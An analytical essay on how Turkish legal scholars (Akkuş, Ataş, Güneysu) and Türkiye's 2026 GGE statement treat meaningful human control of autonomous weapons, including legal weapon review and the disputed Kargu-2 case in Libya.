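Türkiye opposes a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Turkish legal scholars are divided. One favors a ban, another wants international rules that match the level of human control to the weapon and its use, and a third has argued in a single article both for and against writing human control into the law.

### The Turkish vocabulary

Turkish writers translate "meaningful human control" word for word as *anlamlı insan kontrolü*. The adjective is as vague in Turkish as in English. The noun is also ambiguous, because *kontrol etmek* can mean to check something or to control it. Legal writers mean the power to control, which an operator lacks if he or she can look at every target but cannot stop an attack, and so can only check the weapon.

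Two related words are *gözetim* (watching over something) and *denetim* (inspection or review). A supervised autonomous weapon is therefore called *insan gözetimli*, and the legal review of a new weapon is called *hukukîlik denetimi*.

Turkish scholars also sort weapons by whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop (*döngü*). Akkuş (2022), in *Uluslararası İnsancıl Hukukun İnsandışılaştırılması*, an article on the "dehumanization" of IHL, places the operator of the Patriot missile system on the loop. Such systems must react so quickly that their operators may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement. Operators can still shut the system down afterwards, which could prevent further wrong engagements, or step in after a software fault or a cyberattack.

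Akkuş, who teaches law at Girne American University in northern Cyprus, then limits the article to human-out-of-the-loop weapons. This excludes the hardest weapons to classify, those whose supervisor has a veto but too little time to use it.

İsmail Ataş of Dokuz Eylül University asks in *Otonom Silah Sistemlerinin İnsancıl Hukukun Temel İlkelerine Uygunluğunun Sağlanmasında Anlamlı İnsan Kontrolünün* (2022) which level of human control counts as meaningful. He agrees with Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, that a weapon is in practice fully autonomous if its supervisor cannot intervene effectively. Heyns pointed out that a robot may decide within nanoseconds, and that the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the decision. Ataş adds that an operator with very little time will either skip the necessary assessment or make it carelessly.

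Ataş applies this to two defensive systems. The Phalanx gun calculates whether a target is climbing or descending, how fast it is moving and whether it is on course to hit the ship, and the operator can cancel the engagement. Iron Dome, in his account, needs its operator's permission to launch. Amitai and Oren Etzioni, two American authors he cites, therefore classify Phalanx as a human-on-the-loop system and Iron Dome as a human-in-the-loop system. Ataş counts both as autonomous weapons, because the operator of either has only seconds to decide.

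By that test, an approval given within a few seconds is no better than a veto made just as quickly. This is plausible as a judgment about the operator's thinking, but the test doesn't account for what happens when the operator does nothing. In that case Phalanx fires, while Iron Dome, as Ataş describes it, does not.

### Existing law as sufficient

Akkuş returned to the subject in *An Assessment of the Acceptance of Meaningful Human Control as a Norm* (2023), published in the Ankara Bar Association's journal. The article treats meaningful human control as a quality of any lawful attack, not as a label for a class of weapons. In this view, if an attack complies with IHL, the weapon was under meaningful control. It would follow that a veto is not always necessary and is not enough by itself.

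The definition is of little help to an army deciding whether a ten-second veto is adequate. If control is present in every lawful attack, the army must first establish on other grounds that the attack is lawful.

Akkuş's main argument is that a separate standard of control depends on two mistaken premises. One is the technical belief that autonomy takes control away from people. He considers the software a means of human control, because engineers build their understanding of targets and law into it, reviewers test it, and commanders choose it for conditions in which it has worked. This argument holds for situations that somebody foresaw, but it hardly applies to an object that nobody thought to include in the tests, such as a drilling rig.

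Akkuş disputes the premise that international humanitarian law leaves a gap, arguing that planners already break the law if they cannot ensure that a weapon will attack only lawful targets and avoid excessive civilian harm. They also fail in their duties if they cannot be sure that it will abandon or suspend an attack when conditions change.

A munition that only matches vehicle shapes cannot meet that last requirement on its own, so on this reading existing law comes close to requiring a live supervisor for long searches over populated land. Akkuş accepts that a system operating for a long period may need a means of timely intervention, which could come from a person or another system.

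Akkuş also rejects Human Rights Watch's argument that the prohibitions on mines and on chemical and biological weapons show that the law already demands human control. He answers that states restricted these weapons because they are indiscriminate. A mine's pressure switch is a crude way to detect a fighter, and a toxic agent spreads however well an army controls the launcher. A rule on control would therefore add nothing to the rule of distinction.

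The answer is convincing for poison gas, where better control of the launcher would not help, but less so for mines. Someone decides to lay a mine long before it explodes, and nobody reconsiders that decision when a farmer steps on it. A loitering munition without a data link has the same defect for a few hours, because its operator cannot abort the attack.

Akkuş then looks for meaningful human control in existing law and finds it only in non-binding texts. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". The European Parliament used the phrase three times in a 2018 resolution, but neither text defined it. Because states mean such different things by the phrase, Akkuş sees no customary rule, and no general principle of international law until they agree on its purpose.

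### Control as an added requirement

Akkuş also argues the opposite in the same article. In one section he proposes amending Protocol I and the preamble of the CCW. An addition to Article 35 of the Protocol would forbid weapons that operate outside meaningful human control, and another to Article 57 would require such control "at every stage of any combat operation". A few pages later, in the conclusion, he advises against changing the law at all, because the concept is imprecise and could weaken existing rules. The conclusion is presumably his final view, but readers who cite only the draft clauses could present him as supporting a new rule.

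The proposed addition to Article 57 is also very broad. Read literally, it would forbid firing an ordinary shell, because nobody controls a shell after it is fired. Ireland proposed narrower wording in Geneva, under which people would have kept a capacity to act while the system operates, but this still drew objections.

The choice of treaty matters for Türkiye because it has joined the CCW but not Protocol I. Akkuş notes that a debate on Protocol I would bring in 60 states that have joined it but not the CCW, but a new clause in the Protocol would not bind Türkiye. A new clause in the CCW preamble could affect how Türkiye interprets that treaty, though preambles do not normally impose duties of their own.

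Ataş is more consistent. He wants an international instrument and describes human control as completing IHL (*tamamlayıcı*). He thinks software will usually be unable to make the judgments that distinction, proportionality and precautions require in areas where civilians and fighters mix. A weapon may comply with IHL with far less human involvement where civilians are absent, or where it attacks only objects or serves only for defence. One formula for every weapon would therefore ban some uses needlessly.

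He adopts the five levels of control that Sharkey proposed and Amoroso and Tamburrini developed, but he is more permissive than they are. They would accept a time-limited veto only for defence. Ataş would sometimes accept it for attacks too, and would even allow some specific attacks with no human involvement after launch. Before such an attack, someone would have to consider:

- the size and situation of the area
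- the chance that people who are not fighting are there or nearby
- how advanced and predictable the system is
- the type, number and position of the targets

This is hard to reconcile with his view that a veto lasting seconds is not real supervision. He justifies vetoes for attacks partly by citing better sensors and cameras. A better camera may let the operator recognize a drilling mast sooner, but it adds no time to an 8-second dive. He also argues that states will want to use the technology for attack, which is a good reason to expect a strict treaty to fail but not evidence that the veto works. His list of conditions is a sounder basis, because attacking in an empty stretch of sea protects civilians even if the operator reacts too late.

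A Turkish university thesis reaches a similar conclusion from an international security perspective. It argues that states want autonomous weapons because they are fast, effective and relatively cheap, but that these weapons threaten international stability and strain the law on responsibility. The thesis develops a five-stage model of *denetim* and treats meaningful human control as a legal criterion in addition to existing IHL rules. An attack could then comply with IHL and still be unlawful, which makes no sense under Akkuş's definition of control in the Ankara Bar journal.

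### Güneysu and the case for prohibition

Gökhan Güneysu, a professor of international law at Anadolu University, focuses first on the legal review of a weapon before it reaches any operator. *Yeni Silahların Tabi Tutulması Gereken Hukukîlik Denetimi ve Otonom Silah Sistemleri* (Güneysu, 2023) examines Article 36 of Protocol I, which obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use, so an infantry rifle passes even though soldiers have committed many war crimes with rifles.

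Normal use is hard to define for an autonomous weapon. Güneysu distinguishes reliability, whether a system can do what its designers intended, from predictability, whether people can foresee how it will perform when conditions change. A drone with recurring software bugs is unreliable, while one that performs well on a test range may still be unpredictable in fog and darkness, where it might mistake a civilian with a garden tool for a soldier with a gun. If the system keeps learning, its normal use may change after the review.

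Testers often vary one condition at a time, such as rain or darkness, but a battle can change many at once. The number of possible combinations supports his worry. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations. If each combination needed the 299 successful trials calculated earlier for an abort function, reviewers would need about 306,000 successful trials in total. A simulation could run that many, but it would cover only the conditions that somebody had thought to include.

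Güneysu wants reviewers to examine every likely combination of weapons on a drone, and to repeat the review whenever an army adopts a combination they did not consider. For example, a drone reviewed only for dropping grenades would need a new review before it could fire rockets. He also wants reviewers to apply human rights law, because armies and police forces may later use the same weapon in internal conflicts or law enforcement.

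He concludes that Article 36 is unlikely to keep autonomous weapons within the law. A treaty ban seems to him the best choice on humanitarian grounds, but he sees little realistic cause for optimism and expects the race to develop the weapons to accelerate.

His argument is strongest against weapons that learn or that search large and changing areas. It is weaker against a gun that fires only at incoming shells, because the gun's normal use is much easier to define. It also leaves open whether a supervisor could catch the mistakes that a review misses. If an army relies on a supervisor to catch them, the reviewers would have to test operators as well as software, with the real display and time limit.

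### Criminal responsibility and evidence about operators

Güneysu illustrates the problem of responsibility with an armed drone that searches a set area by itself, classifies a civilian bus as a military transport and attacks it. The attack violates IHL, but no person misidentified the bus or gave the final order. He thinks it would be almost impossible to find the intent that a war crime requires.

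This is persuasive if nobody could have expected the error, but less so if the commander had read test results that warned of it. Güneysu goes further and suggests that this gap in responsibility is one of the main reasons major powers develop the weapons. He gives no evidence for that motive, and speed, reach and lower risk to soldiers are enough reason for an army to want them.

Ataş expects graded levels of control to help prevent the gap, but does not explain how an operator with a few seconds would acquire guilty knowledge. Akkuş gives two answers in the Ankara Bar journal. He first argues that real-time human control is needed so that the weapon's actions reflect someone's intentions. He later argues that civilian harm would result from a deliberate human act, a system error or unavoidable collateral damage, and that existing law already covers all three. It does, but there may still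 be nobody to convict after an honest error.

These writers base their arguments about the operator mostly on other legal and policy texts and on hypothetical cases, not on experiments. They focus on how much time the operator has, so they say little about an operator who has enough time but trusts an incorrect target label. Akkuş cites the Patriot missile system as an example of human supervision but does not discuss how its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

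Akkuş gives the example of soldiers about to enter a compound where they expect to find insurgents. Children wearing ceremonial Sikh daggers run after a ball towards the gate, and their father shouts a warning in a language the soldiers do not understand. Akkuş expects a commander to see a frightened parent, while software might register armed people approaching fast. This comparison assumes that the commander is at the gate. A supervisor far away might see four moving figures labelled "armed", and would have to work out what was happening before the last abort point.

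Akkuş's suggestions for the software suit this problem better than a veto alone. If there is doubt, the system should treat people as civilians and cancel the attack. If it has trouble identifying people protected by law, it should request the commander's approval and return to base if the commander refuses. Both rules make restraint the default, but neither helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification.

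### Türkiye's statement of September 2026

Hours before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus because, in its understanding, the set of elements creates no new legal obligations and does not prejudge any future instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. It treated the document as a "technical reference".

Türkiye said that references to control and human judgment establish no legal standards beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use.

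Few governments were asking for constant control by then. The statement leaves open whether people must remain able to intervene while the weapon operates, an issue that still divided governments.

Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36(d) suggests that limits set before launch could be enough. Türkiye understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is fairly uncontroversial. Self-protection could mean that a drone turns away from a missile or that it fires at the radar guiding the missile. Only the second involves choosing a target, and Türkiye did not specify which it meant.

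Türkiye repeated that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or a basis for one. It preferred a framework, adopted by consensus within the CCW, that records where states agree.

Its last point was that nothing in the report should limit legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That position could make legal reviews harder. Güneysu stresses that the duty of review applies to states that buy weapons as much as to those that make them, and he wants reviewers to know the results of performance tests. A buyer can test a drone without seeing its source code, but may not know which vehicles to test it on without some knowledge of the training data.

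| Question | Ataş | Akkuş in the Ankara Bar journal | Güneysu | Türkiye's government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a veto enough? | Not real supervision if it lasts seconds, but acceptable for some uses | Only if the attack meets IHL | Not his focus, and he doubts that reviews can make the weapons safe | No position stated |
| Is human control a separate legal standard? | It should complete IHL through graded rules | No, in the conclusion | He prefers a ban | No |
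| Should there be a new treaty? | Yes, to regulate | Yes in one section, no in the conclusion | A ban, though he thinks it unlikely | No |

The government's position is closest to Akkuş's conclusion that existing law is sufficient, but Akkuş relies largely on Article 57 of Protocol I, a treaty Türkiye has not joined.

### Outside Protocol I

The Protocol's rules bind Türkiye's armed forces only where they are also customary law. Ataş treats the duty of precaution in Article 57 as customary law. If he is right, a Turkish operator who recognizes the drilling mast must do everything feasible to stop the attack.

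Legal review is more contested. Güneysu reports that the United States and Sweden were reviewing weapons before the Protocol took effect, but he does not think this early practice was widespread or uniform enough to create a customary rule. In his view, the treaty duty later became custom and now also binds states outside the Protocol, except persistent objectors, which are states that openly and consistently opposed a rule while it was forming. Ataş also considers the duty customary.

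The government reserved its position on clauses that use the word "must", including the one on legal reviews. It said these clauses apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and gave as an example that it is not a party to Protocol I. Its acceptance of the clauses did not mean it acknowledged that they reflect settled customary law.

This probably does not make Türkiye a persistent objector. Declining to acknowledge a rule is weaker than rejecting it, and according to Güneysu, the rule on reviews had already formed by 2023. A state that objects only after a rule has formed is still bound by it. The statement could still help Türkiye argue that its agreement in Geneva is not evidence of customary law.

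Türkiye says that human control requires nothing beyond existing IHL, but it does not specify which precautions and reviews existing IHL requires of Türkiye. The statement therefore leaves unclear whether a Turkish commander would regard an abort function as a legal duty, a sensible precaution or an optional feature.

### The Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with rotors made by the Turkish company STM, is the best-known test of these positions. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones and loitering munitions had attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar during fighting there in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

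The panel's report does not establish that an autonomous weapon hunted people, although many news reports took it as the first such case. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but it does not document a particular attack in which one selected its own target, or identify anyone killed in that way. The absence of a data link does not prove that a Kargu-2 selected its own target either, because an operator may have marked the target before the link failed, as happens with many Ukrainian drones.

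STM's chief executive responded in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. That would make it a semi-autonomous weapon, at least as STM intended armies to use it. STM has an interest in giving this answer, and there is no public record from Libya to check it against. The mission logs could settle the dispute if they recorded which mode the drone was in, who selected the target and when the link was working.

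Güneysu's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Humanitarian Principle of Distinction* (2024) mentions the Kargu-2 only briefly, as a drone that reportedly navigates autonomously. He focuses on autonomy in identifying, assessing and engaging targets, and does not count navigation among a weapon's critical functions because civilian aircraft and vehicles use it too. On this view, the Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon if it could "find" targets, but not if it could only navigate autonomously.

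Güneysu cites STM's own product page, which advertises the drone as "combat proven". In his article on legal review, he lists the proven performance of a system's components in battle among the factors relevant to reliability. Such performance is much weaker evidence of predictability, since a drone that worked against vehicles in one desert may behave differently in a town.

The two accounts of the weapon lead to different results:

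| Standard | If an operator must press a button | If it finds and attacks targets without a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ataş | Level 3, but the operator needs enough time to assess the target | Level 5, acceptable only for some specific attacks |
| Akkuş in the Ankara Bar journal | Lawful if the attack meets IHL | Lawful only if planners can ensure that it will attack lawful targets and break off when conditions change |
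| Güneysu | Not autonomous in its critical functions | Autonomous, and hard for any review to approve with confidence |
| Türkiye's statement | Compatible | Apparently compatible if a person authorized the mission parameters and the attack meets IHL |

In the situation the panel described, the drone's users could not veto its attacks, so civilians and soldiers trying to surrender would depend on the limits those users had set before launch. The panel described the targets as retreating forces. Retreating soldiers are normally still lawful targets, but those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are not, and Akkuş doubts that software can recognize them.

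Protocol I would have helped little even if Türkiye had joined it, because it governs international armed conflicts and the fighting in Libya was largely a civil war, in which customary law matters more. This supports Güneysu's advice that reviewers should consider internal conflicts before an army adopts or exports a weapon.

The characterization that the GGE adopted in 2026 is based on a weapon's capabilities, which would make part of the dispute less important. A Kargu-2 that could find and attack targets alone would count as autonomous even if operators in Libya had triggered every attack. Türkiye accepted the characterization only as a description that does not prejudge later agreements.
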